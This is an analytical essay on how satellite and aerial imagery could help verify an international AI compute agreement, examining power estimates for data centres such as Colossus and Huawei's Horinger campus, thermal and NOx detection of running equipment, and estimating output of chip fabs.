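All these error figures assume that the analyst has identified the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and the model gave an estimate of 1,500 MW, almost 50% more than the entire New Carlisle campus. The estimate was too high because the model included the heat that evaporating water would remove, but the condensers' fans only blow air.

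A mix-up that made a site look 50 per cent larger than it was would be much harder to notice than one that produced an absurd result, because the estimate would still be believable. An analyst would probably discover it only by comparing the estimate with other evidence.

The method cannot be used at Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans to count. Epoch AI leaves this design out of its cooling model and has to estimate such sites from other evidence, such as permits or company statements. This is a serious gap because Amazon owns the AI site with the most IT power, and it would be worse in a country that does not publish permits.

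### Checking one estimate against another

Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where it can. An air quality permit may list every backup generator with its capacity, and operators often install enough generators to cover a site's peak power, though less often at the largest AI sites. But permits describe plans, which can change. Cooling equipment in a recent image is evidence of what the operator has installed, but power estimates based on it have a wider margin of error.

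Abilene is the best-documented example. Epoch AI has six sources for its total facility power, some direct reports and others based on the cooling and chip models. Their estimates range from 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure. The middle of the range is about 165 MW, so the choice must have involved some judgement about which sources to believe.

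Six sources provide weaker confirmation if some of them depend on one another. For example, Epoch AI's figures for the chips that xAI owns come from its own study of xAI's data centres. If Epoch AI used those figures to check its estimates of the same data centres, their agreement would prove nothing. Epoch AI says it therefore uses only the independent parts of its ownership data. Verifiers would need to be equally careful with a government's declaration and a company's press release, which may both come from the same office.

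At Colossus, the cooling equipment gives a much wider range of power estimates. The site has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, which is unusual, so an analyst has to use both models. According to the Federation, Epoch AI's estimates run from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. The range includes the published figure, but it is wide enough to include almost any plausible guess for a site of this kind.

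The substations at Colossus allow a tighter estimate. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, labelled a satellite image to show an 8 MW substation north-east of the building and a planned 150 MW one to the north-west. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation, to the south-east, about the same size as the north-western one. The Federation infers that it can also supply about 150 MW, which would bring the total to 308 MW. The utility's own figures add up to 300 MW: 8 from the old substation, 142 from the new one, and another 150 that it expected to supply from the autumn of 2025.

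The Federation calls this estimate only marginally accurate, which seems harsh for an error of less than 3 per cent. The stronger reason for caution is its reliance on information from the utility. The image showed that the third substation was about the same size as its neighbour, but an analyst could estimate its capacity only because the utility had published a figure for the neighbour. The utility had also announced the additional 150 MW five months before the image was taken, so the estimate was not blind. Substations also indicate only the power that comes from the grid, so this method leaves out the gas turbines at Colossus.

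### Horinger, where permits are lacking

An AI agreement would probably need estimates for sites with far less public paperwork than these. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the most useful example so far. Epoch AI could draw on regulatory filings for Google's Omaha site, but it says its Horinger entry relies instead on images, the cooling model, company disclosures and estimates of which chips Huawei had available.

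Epoch AI published a full report on Huawei's Horinger data center on 6 November 2026. A condensed version, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), puts the site's IT power for AI at up to 286 MW. The directory entry gives 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The two power figures differ because they cover different things.

The larger figure covers four buildings with dense cooling. Three of them were operating by August 2026, according to Epoch AI, which expects the fourth to open in December. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. Without that adjustment, the estimate for the three operating buildings would be about 224 MW. The adjustment lowers the estimate by nearly a quarter, but it relies on a reported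 figure for the whole district that satellites cannot check.

Analysts also have to decide which buildings to count. Epoch AI leaves out the campus's northern zone because its cooling does not look strong enough for AI work. This is sensible, but it would miss AI chips that an operator had spread thinly through an ordinary data hall.

The cooling model's estimate of 286 MW can be checked against independent power figures. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article about the report, mentions a substation capacity of 304 MW and backup generators totalling 230 MW, and the estimate lies between the two. But if 304 MW is everything the substation can deliver, it has to power the cooling too, and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would leave 217 to 253 MW for computing. This range is within a factor of 1.4 of the cooling estimate, but it suggests that 286 MW may be a little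 high.

The computing capacity is less certain than the power. Xataka reports that Epoch AI estimated there were about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI rates a 910C at 76 per cent of an H100, so the newer chips account for almost all of the 81,000 H100-equivalents. The images help to determine the number of chips, through the estimate of power, but not their type. Epoch AI infers the types from Huawei's sales, and it relies on outside analysts' estimates of the sales volumes.

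ChinaTalk commissioned two independent estimates of all the AI computing capacity available to China, and both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Although they agree, ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into the country. If Huawei had filled a few halls at Horinger with smuggled Nvidia chips, the halls would have much more computing capacity with the same cooling towers outside.

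Even so, the report's main conclusion, that Horinger has far less computing capacity than Colossus 2, looks safe. Cottier and Bye put Horinger's capacity at roughly 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. If Epoch AI had underestimated the power by a factor of 1.4, every rack was full, and every chip was a B200, Horinger would have about 380,000 H100-equivalents, around a third of the 1,112,000 that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 2. Images can therefore show that one site is far smaller than another, even when the estimate for the smaller one could be several times too low.

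Forecasts for the site are less certain because they also depend on assumptions about chips that Huawei has not yet installed. Epoch AI expects another building to open in early 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It would add 135 MW of IT power but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 275 per megawatt, compared with about 480 in the operating buildings. At Omaha, by contrast, Epoch AI expects new chips to raise computing capacity much faster than power. Analysts therefore cannot safely assume that a newer building has more computing capacity per megawatt, at least when capacity is measured in H100-equivalents.

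### How much of Heim and Pilz's objection survives

Before Epoch AI released its data on these sites, Heim and Pilz argued that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Later results affect the three parts of this objection differently.

Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power capacity. The estimate for Omaha came within 1 per cent of the permit, and most of Epoch AI's other checks came within about 20 per cent. Estimates are typically off by a factor of up to 1.4, which is small enough to tell a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, though individual errors can be much larger, as with Colossus. But according to the Federation, Heim and Pilz's objection was about power consumption, where they have a stronger case. Counting cooling units gives the most power a site could use, but not how much it is using on a particular day.

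The information about chips at Horinger and Abilene came mainly from sources other than images. At Horinger, Epoch AI worked out the types of chip from sales estimates, and at Abilene the developer, Crusoe, had published the number of chips. Images provided an approximate opening date and some evidence of how densely the operator had packed the equipment. This approach would make it fairly easy to assess an owner who bought chips openly, but not one who wanted to hide a purchase. Verifiers of an AI agreement would have to worry most about owners who hide their purchases.

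An analyst who knows the type of chip and the share of racks in use can estimate the number of chips about as accurately as the power. Without this information, the estimate may be wrong by a factor of two or three. The Federation, which set out to answer Heim and Pilz, concedes much of this and recommends using images to verify construction and visible equipment "rather than for measuring compute".

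Neither side has had a fair test. The American sites came with permits, utility announcements or statements from their owners, and Epoch AI used some of its reference values to tune the model. Horinger has no outside figure for the true number of chips. A better test would give analysts only images of a site whose capacity somebody else knows, then compare their estimates with that capacity. Any government or cloud company that has a few large data centres could arrange one.

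## Telling whether a site is running

To verify that training has paused or a data centre has shut down, an analyst needs to know how much of the site's capacity is in use.

Researchers without meter readings usually assume an average load. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates the yearly electricity use of 403 large American sites by multiplying each site's capacity by the hours in a year and by a coefficient for average load. This is a sensible way to estimate a national total, but it cannot help verify a pause, because a site would get the same estimate whether it was running at full load or had shut down the day before.

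Better evidence has to come from something that changes when the machines run. Satellites can record some of the heat, the movement of large fans and, at sites that burn gas for power, the exhaust.

### Heat on the outside

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, and software converts the measurement to a temperature by assuming how well the surface emits infrared. Paint and concrete emit nearly the maximum possible at their temperature. Bare metal emits far less and also reflects the cold sky, so a hot metal duct can look cool.

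Infrared radiation does not pass through an ordinary roof, so a thermal camera on a satellite records only the temperature of the roof and of whatever stands outdoors. The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) describes HotSat-2 as able to show human activity inside a structure, but its camera has the same limit. Thermal images are still useful at a data centre because much of the cooling equipment is outside. Working chillers blow out warm air, and their casings warm up. Transformers lose a little of the power that passes through them as heat, and the exhaust stacks of generators and turbines get much hotter than anything else on the site. If one row of chillers is warm and an identical row beside it is at air temperature, the cold row is probably off.

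In December 2025, SatVu, the company that owns HotSat-2, released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal image of a very large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company says the image shows distinct heat at the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and makes clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. It called the image "near-real-time" but didn't say when it was taken. HotSat-2 had not yet launched, and The National reports that SatVu's earlier satellite operated for only six months in 2023. If the image came from that satellite, it was about two years old.

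The lack of anything to check the image against matters more than its age. SatVu did not say how much power the mine was using when the satellite passed over, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warm areas match the load. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade report, repeats the company's claims without testing them.

The thermal imaging satellite HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026. According to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*, it has since recorded heat at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the authorities announced activity there. This suggests that satellites can detect activity quickly, though a refinery is an easier target than a data centre. The Federation of American Scientists expects that data halls, chillers and substations would probably be visible at 3.5-metre resolution, but leaves studying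 them to future research. There seems to be no independent test of satellite thermal imagery at a data centre. Comparing a dozen dated images with a site's meter readings would be a good first test.

### Why heat does not convert into megawatts

Even a perfect thermal image would not give a site's power use, because radiation carries away very little of the heat. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

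Radiated power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10^-8 × area × temperature^4

The area is in square metres, the temperature in kelvins and the result in watts. Emissivity is 1 for a perfect emitter. With an emissivity of 1, 10,000 square metres of roof and cooling equipment radiates 4.59 MW at 300 K (27 °C) and 5.24 MW at 310 K (37 °C). Warming the whole area by ten degrees therefore adds only about 0.6 MW.

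If the site uses 100 MW, those extra 0.6 MW are less than 1 per cent of its heat. To shed all 100 MW by radiation, the surface would have to reach roughly 380 °C. A real site sheds most of its heat through moving air or evaporating water. Fans could carry away 100 MW by warming ten tonnes of air a second by ten degrees. Cooling towers could do it by evaporating about 40 kilograms of water a second, while staying cooler than a sunlit roof.

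The temperature of the equipment also depends on how the operator runs it. If the fans move twice as much air, the same heat warms the air only half as much. A site with fast fans can therefore look cooler than a site with slow fans even if it uses more power.

Sunlight makes the comparison harder still. Around noon it can deliver 1,000 watts per square metre, so a pale roof of 10,000 square metres that absorbs 30 per cent takes in 3 MW, about five times the difference in the example. Solicitors Journal's *Fieldfisher guides SatVu on satellite launch* describes HotSat-2's sensors as mid-wave infrared, a band in which some reflected sunlight also reaches the camera by day. Night images avoid direct sun, but dark roofs and concrete stay warm for hours after sunset. Wind cools exposed surfaces, rain wets them, and cloud hides them.

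HotSat-2 passes over at noon and midnight, and the midnight passes should be more useful for observing data centres. The satellite records for at most a minute on each pass. An operator who knew the timetable could pause computing during a pass, although warm equipment takes a while to cool.

Analysts can avoid many of these problems by comparing rows of chillers within a single image, where the weather is the same for all of them, or by comparing one row with itself over many nights with similar conditions. This could show whether equipment is on or off, and perhaps whether it is running at a higher load than last month.

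A chiller can be cold while the hall is running, because operators install spare units and may need few of their units in winter. It can also be warm when a site is complying with a pause, since chips that are switched on but idle still use some power. The clearest evidence of a shutdown would be a large site that had been warm for months and then stayed cold on every clear night after the shutdown date. It would be much harder to tell whether a site had halved its computing.

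### Coloured fringes on fans

Ordinary optical images occasionally show evidence of movement. Many imaging satellites record red, green and blue light with separate rows of detectors, which pass over the same spot a fraction of a second apart. Software then lines up the three images so that the ground matches, but a fan blade that moved between them appears in a different place in each, which leaves coloured fringes around it.

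Suppose a cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres across turns twice a second, and the satellite records two colours a tenth of a second apart. The tip of each blade moves about 3.5 metres in that time, or seven pixels at a resolution of 50 cm, which produces a colour fringe in the image. If the fan is still, the colours line up.

In a note of 18 August 2026, Epoch AI judged Building 5 at Huawei's Horinger campus to be operational because its structure was complete and some of the cooling-tower fans showed coloured motion artefacts. The artefacts are much better evidence of operation than a finished roof, and they were visible in an image the analysts needed anyway.

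The fans' movement is weaker evidence of how much computing was going on. Engineers run the fans when they test a new cooling system, and wind can turn a fan that has no power. Only some of the fans were moving, which could mean that the hall was partly empty, or that it was full but needed only some of its cooling towers that day. The fringes don't reliably give the fans' speed either. The blades are identical, so an analyst cannot tell whether a fan has turned by one blade's spacing or two.

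The method also needs daylight and large fans. A typical chiller fan is too small to produce a clear fringe, even in an image with 30 cm resolution.

### Exhaust from gas turbines

Most data centres take their power from the grid, and the cables look the same whether or not current is flowing. But some of the largest new AI sites burn gas in turbines beside them because a grid connection would take years. Satellites can detect the heat and pollution from those turbines.

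A hot stack is far easier to detect than a warm chiller, because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. A surface at 700 K radiates about 30 times as much as it would at 300 K. One square metre at 700 K would more than triple the radiation from a 3.5-metre pixel otherwise at 300 K.

Turbines also produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), including nitrogen dioxide, which absorbs sunlight at particular wavelengths. NASA's TEMPO instrument measures this absorption. It stays above the same part of the Earth and scans the United States every hour of daylight. Each of its pixels covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, which is larger than most data centre campuses, so it can't separate the turbines' emissions from those of a road or power plant beside them. Researchers have to look for changes over time and for plumes that follow the wind.

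In 2026, two groups used satellite scans to measure pollution from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis. The turbines stand about 1.5 kilometres from the site, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, rotated each cloud-free scan so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged the scans over two-week periods, and subtracted the pollution from before the turbines arrived. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared each scan with scans from the same day and hour in 2024 and 2025. Within 5 kilometres of the turbines, nitrogen dioxide from April to July rose by about half relative to the surrounding area. In data from a different satellite instrument, TROPOMI, the rise was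 the most anomalous among 656 urban locations in the United States.

The two studies leave little doubt that the turbines were running. They disagree about almost everything more precise.

| | Gauld and colleagues | Qiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scans in light wind | Discarded | Gave about three-quarters of the increase |
| Change first detectable | December 2025 | By May 2026 |
| Emissions | 870 kg of NOx an hour after February 2026 | 216 kg an hour from April to July 2026 |
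| Basis for that figure | Satellite data | Records of the turbines and their use |
| Detection limit | Above 47 kg an hour | About 100 kg an hour |

The slightly different dates can't explain a fourfold gap in emissions. Qiang and colleagues assume that turbines without catalytic converters emit about 0.46 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour. At that rate, emitting 870 kg an hour would take about 1,900 MW of such turbines running at full power, but the site had only about 930 MW of them on average. Either the turbines are much dirtier than the records suggest or the satellite estimate is too high.

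There are reasons to doubt the satellite estimate. Gauld and colleagues tested their method on seven power plants that measure their own emissions, found that its results were too low by a factor of 1.78, and scaled up the Colossus 2 figures by the same factor. But those plants are in remote places, where the background is simpler than in Memphis. Without the correction, the estimate would be about 490 kg an hour. Scheduled gas deliveries to the site also lend some support to Qiang and colleagues, as they imply 181 to 309 kg an hour from mid-July to September. However, that calculation relies on emission rates measured at other turbines, so it does not settle which estimate is right.

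For verification, the trend in emissions may be more useful than the total. Gauld and colleagues found that emissions lagged behind the number of turbines on site, which suggests that xAI was running only some of them. Counting turbines in an optical image would not have shown this.

Catalytic converters make turbines much harder to detect with this method because they cut NOx emissions to about 0.04 kg per megawatt-hour. With a detection limit of 100 kg an hour, the method can detect roughly 220 MW of turbines without converters, but it takes 2,500 MW of turbines with them to reach the same limit. The permanent plant that xAI is building at Southaven will have about 1,240 MW of capacity and converters on all 41 turbines. Gauld and colleagues put its permitted emissions at 47 kg an hour, too little for them to detect. An existing gas plant 1.5 kilometres from the turbines emits about 20 kg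 an hour and contributes almost nothing to the signal.

Most of the turbines without converters have to leave Southaven between March and July 2027. Qiang and colleagues expect local nitrogen dioxide to fall clearly when they go. If the permanent plant takes over, the chips could be running as much as before, but an analyst relying on the plume would think much of the site had shut down.

Smaller turbine fleets are also hard to measure. University of Tennessee researchers looked for a change in satellite data after June 2024 at Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site. Chow (2025) reported their results for TIME in *Inside Memphis' Battle Against Elon Musk’s xAI Data Center*. According to Blavity's account of the figures, average nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 per cent, while peak levels right around the site rose by 79 per cent. A 3 per cent average rise in a polluted city is weak evidence that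 a site is running, and peaks depend heavily on the weather. Turbines may also supply only part of a site's power, as they do at Colossus 1.

Fuel and electricity records come closer to measuring actual use. Qiang and colleagues found in federal filings that the contracted pipeline capacity for the Southaven site rose on 7 May 2026, the same month the turbines reached 1,500 MW. A data centre that runs around the clock may draw nearly as much electricity at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., unlike an office or a factory with one shift. A flat load is only a hint, because aluminium smelters have one too. Satellites can't read electricity meters, so verifiers would need the utility's data or the state's permission to install their own.

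### The turbines at Colossus

The dispute over the turbines at Colossus 1 is the best example so far of people using overhead images to argue about whether equipment was running. The images came from aircraft, but the same questions would apply to satellite images.

xAI announced the site in June 2024 and began installing gas turbines soon afterwards. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a detailed chronology, though the Center is a party's lawyer: it represents the turbines' opponents. In August 2024 it asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits, and the department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

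That spring the Center and SouthWings, a group that arranges flights for conservationists, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines. The Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts their combined capacity at 422 MW. According to the Center's chronology, xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines, and the county did not approve them until 2 July 2025. This contradicts the common description of the case as 35 turbines against permits for 15, and the Federation's dating of those permits to 2024.

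The photographs showed how many turbines there were but not how many were running. Paul Young, the mayor of Memphis, said that only 15 were. The Center arranged another flight on 24 April, this time with a thermal camera. According to Oil & Gas Watch, at least 33 of the 35 turbines were "running at full heat". Gas Outlook says more cautiously that 33 were emitting heat, which suggested that they were operating. That wording is better, because a hot turbine may be running well below full power. Still, 33 hot turbines are very hard to reconcile with the mayor's figure of 15.

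Images could not show whether xAI was allowed to run the turbines. The county treated turbines that stayed for less than a year as temporary and exempt from permits, but the Center argued that no such exemption applied. In June 2025 the Center gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI then removed the turbines that its permit would not cover. The Tri-State Defender reported that the July permit allowed 15 permanent turbines with catalytic converters.

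Opponents appealed, and the local air pollution board heard the case on 15 December 2025. According to the Tri-State Defender, xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud". The Health Department's lawyer said that the federal Environmental Protection Agency had told the department that such turbines needed no permit. The board dismissed the appeal as moot by six votes to one, since the temporary turbines were already gone (Action News 5, *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI's turbine use*, 2025). It therefore never decided whether xAI had broken the rules in April, when the images were taken.

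In January 2026 the EPA revised its standards for turbines. The Center reads the revision as confirming that even portable turbines need permits. By then the same dispute had reached Southaven, where Mississippi's regulators had decided in July 2025 that turbines on trailers were mobile and temporary and needed no permit. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* used thermal footage from a drone to show turbines running at the site. The NAACP sued in April 2026, when the site had at least 27 turbines. Gauld and colleagues count 69 by August. An order that the state agreed with xAI's subsidiary in July and amended in September bars new temporary turbines and requires the existing ones to be removed by set dates.

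Judge Debra Brown has so far sided with the NAACP. On 19 October 2026 she refused to let the Justice Department end the suit, though she did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. On 30 October she rejected xAI's request to dismiss it. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She has not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for an order to shut down the turbines.

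Two flights within a few weeks showed how many turbines Colossus 1 had and roughly how many were hot, but the argument about the word "temporary" is in its second year. A pause on AI computing could lead to a similar argument if the parties did not agree beforehand whether maintenance, testing or idling counted as running.

### Training, serving users or mining bitcoin

None of this evidence shows what the chips are computing, because the chillers, fans and turbines respond to how much power the chips use, whatever the work. The equipment that SatVu described as active at Rockdale was cooling and powering bitcoin machines. An AI site or an ordinary cloud data centre could look much the same.

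Changes in a site's power use over time might give more information, such as whether it is training a model or serving users. The chips in a large training run tend to work in step, so the site's power can rise and fall within seconds, while demand from users follows their waking hours. But a satellite that passes twice a day would record neither pattern, and an operator could blur both by running different jobs at once. Scher and Thiergart think that if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive the verifiers, it would be difficult to classify the work even from measurements of the chips' own power consumption. They are more hopeful if inspectors also get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors would then have correctly labelled examples for comparison.

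Satellites could help verify that a whole site has shut down, provided the verifiers get enough clear nights. If the agreement banned only training and let the operator continue serving users, the chillers would stay warm and the fans would keep turning, so verifiers would need checks inside the building.

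## What images show of chip factories

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. If the second task succeeds, verifiers need to search for unmonitored chips only at the start of an agreement, because no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards.

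Advanced chips are also made at far fewer sites than those where computing is done. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose fabs as one of the places where verifiers would first register a chip. With so few sites, verifiers could photograph each one every week, but they would still have to work out what was happening inside.

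### The parts of an advanced fab

Chipmakers build circuits on silicon wafers, thin discs usually 300 millimetres across, in hundreds of steps over two to three months. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the machines stand in a cleanroom, where filters keep the air almost free of particles. Most of the rest of the site supplies the cleanroom or deals with its waste.

| Part | What it does | What an image may show |
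|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom building | Houses the production machines | A very large block with a wide, flat roof |
| Air handling and exhaust treatment | Supplies filtered air and cleans acidic or toxic fumes | Thick ducts, scrubbers and rows of stacks |
| Gas plant | Separates nitrogen from air and stores other gases | A tall, narrow column and cylindrical tanks |
| Water and wastewater works | Purify water for rinsing wafers and treat it afterwards | Tanks and open basins |
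| Substation and utility building | Supply electricity and chilled water | Transformers, chillers and cooling towers |
| Wafer bridge | Carries wafers between buildings | An enclosed corridor well above the ground |

The gas plant and exhaust scrubbers help distinguish a fab from a data centre, which has no chemical processes. Display-screen factories can also have both, so an analyst would still want other evidence that a site makes chips.

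The size of a fab's waterworks is a poor guide to its production, because two fabs with the same output could take in very different amounts of water depending on how much they recycle. TSMC aims to recycle 90 per cent of the water at its fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, according to a company announcement published by GPEC, the city's economic development council.

Images can track the construction of a fab much as they track a data centre's, and they give more warning of a new fab than of a new data centre. The American memory maker Micron broke ground on a fab in Singapore in January 2026 and expects the first wafers in the second half of 2028, according to the press release reposted by 单字一个翔 (2026) in *美光在新加坡动工建设先进晶圆制造厂*.

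A finished building may be far from full production. CNews' *Вопреки санкциям США сверхуспешный китайский чипмейкер построит два новых завода* (2026) relays a Reuters report on the third fab of YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory. In April 2026 construction was complete and the company was installing machines. Reuters' sources expected the fab to process 50,000 wafers a month by early 2027, half its capacity. The fab will probably look much the same from above at half capacity as at full.

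### From cleanroom area to wafers

The cleanroom's area sets a rough ceiling on output, because the machines take up space:

Wafers per month = cleanroom area × wafers per square metre per month

The second number has to come from a fab whose owner has published both figures. When TSMC began building Fab 15 in Taichung in 2010, it announced a cleanroom of about 104,000 square metres and a capacity of more than 100,000 wafers a month. That is roughly one wafer per square metre. Fab 15 was meant for chips of the 28-nanometre generation. (These labels no longer measure anything on the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process with denser circuits.)

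TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan is a good test because its 5-nanometre process is much newer than Fab 15's. In 2018 the company announced 160,000 square metres of cleanroom there, which would produce about 154,000 wafers a month at Fab 15's ratio of wafers to cleanroom area. TSMC announced a capacity of just over a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month. The estimate is 85 per cent too high, mainly because newer chips go through more steps, so each wafer occupies the machines for longer.

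Fab 18's ratio, about half a wafer a month per square metre, should suit other advanced fabs better. TSMC says the cleanrooms in its Arizona fabs, like those in all its advanced fabs, are about twice the industry-standard size. If each Arizona fab has as much cleanroom space as one of Fab 18's three phases, it could process about 28,000 wafers a month. AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* suggests around 25,000, but AnandTech also inferred its figure from cleanroom size, so the agreement is hardly an independent check. An analyst who does not know the process generation should allow for an error of about a factor of two.

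Both calculations start from a published area, which an analyst with only an image would also have to estimate. The cleanroom takes up about a sixth of Fab 18's total floor area of 950,000 square metres. The rest includes offices and the floors of pumps and pipes that serve the cleanroom. Some memory fabs also stack one cleanroom above another. Micron's Singapore fab will have 65,000 square metres (700,000 square feet) of cleanroom, which could fit under a roof of half that area if the company built it on two floors.

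Even an exact wafer count would leave the number of AI chips very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950 chips in 2026. Each contains two computing dies, separate pieces of silicon of roughly 400 square millimetres. About 140 dies fit on a wafer, so if half of them worked, the year's production would take about 31,000 wafers, or 2,500 a month.

Estimates of the available capacity vary widely, but the Ascend 950 needs only a small share of the wafers on either figure below. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives less than 20,000, presumably also a month, for the whole country in February. Part of the gap could come from the difference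 between capacity and output, or from different definitions of "advanced". If SMIC moved more of its lines from phone processors to AI chips, its fabs would look the same in satellite images.

Images do not reveal a factory's process generation or its yield (the share of dies that work). Analysts learned about SMIC's processes by taking chips apart. In 2023 the research firm TechInsights found evidence of a 7-nanometre SMIC process in a Huawei phone, according to IET's *New Huawei smartphone includes advanced China-made chip, surprising analysts*. The firm identified a newer version in another phone two years later, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

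Another teardown, cited by Epoch AI, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C contained computing dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. An analyst who assumed that Chinese fabs had made Huawei's chips would have wrongly credited those fabs with silicon from Taiwan and South Korea.

### Images of Chinese fabs

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three new chip plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen. The newspaper compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. According to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the images came from Planet Labs and show a huge complex that had been under construction since 2022.

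The link with Huawei rested mostly on evidence other than the images. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* reproduces the opening of the newspaper's report, which cites visits near the sites and several people familiar with the matter. The report also mentions that the three plants share a distinctive style, which is weak evidence of a common owner because one developer or architect could have worked for several companies.

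The Financial Times attributed one plant, for 7-nanometre phone and AI chips, to Huawei itself, and the other two to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, which makes memory. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that other sources think the supposed Huawei plant was probably SwaySure's. They add that the South Korean outlet The Elec analysed satellite images and concluded that SwaySure runs three fabs. Who runs the plants and what they make is disputed and has not been publicly confirmed.

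Company records do not settle the ownership question. Sinocities' *China's Chip Cities* notes that the Chinese registry names a city-owned investment group as the sole owner of SiCarrier, but the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases. If an agreement gave each company a production quota, verifiers would face the same problem of working out who owns what.

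Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, use images in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* to argue that two SMIC fabs share equipment and are effectively one fab. The images show the buildings joined by a wafer bridge, which contains an automated overhead track. American export rules treat the buildings as separate. One makes advanced chips and is on a list of restricted buyers, while the other may import many machines because it officially makes only older types of chip.

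The bridge makes sharing easy, but the image does not show any sharing. Patel and colleagues infer the sharing from SMIC's motive and opportunity. They make the same inference, with less evidence, about two pairs of neighbouring companies in Shenzhen. Pengjin was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a restricted chipmaker, and Pensun had a fab next to SMIC. An AI agreement could avoid part of this argument by counting any buildings joined by a wafer bridge as one fab, whoever owns them.

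CFi.CN's *卫星遥感确认半导体资本开支加速 洁净室板块迎建设高峰* (2026) describes how Chinese investment analysts used images from China's Jilin-1 satellites to check construction at TSMC's site in Arizona and Micron's projects in Idaho, New York, Singapore and Japan. They wanted to identify cleanroom contractors whose shares might rise. The visible progress broadly matched what the companies had disclosed, which makes this the best-confirmed of these cases, though only for construction. The analysts also concluded that work was moving on to the cleanrooms and machinery inside, but images of the exterior can support that only indirectly.

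### Memory and packaging plants

An AI chip also needs memory that supplies data fast enough. The leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked ordinary memory dies. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is now trying to make HBM too.

Memory could limit Chinese AI chip production more than logic does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all types in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Many of the others depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Verifiers who knew CXMT's HBM output could estimate the maximum number of chips Huawei could make with CXMT's memory.

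Satellites would have trouble measuring how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) a factory makes. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Part of the increase will come from new capacity, which may require buildings that a satellite can photograph. The rest will come from switching existing lines to HBM, which need not change the exterior of a fab. HBM's share of CXMT's memory wafers could rise from 9 per cent in 2026 to more than 30 per cent by 2030.

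A limit on HBM would also not cover every AI chip. Half of the Ascend chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are a version that probably uses slower, more ordinary memory. Chips of this version are worse at some tasks, but they still count as AI chips.

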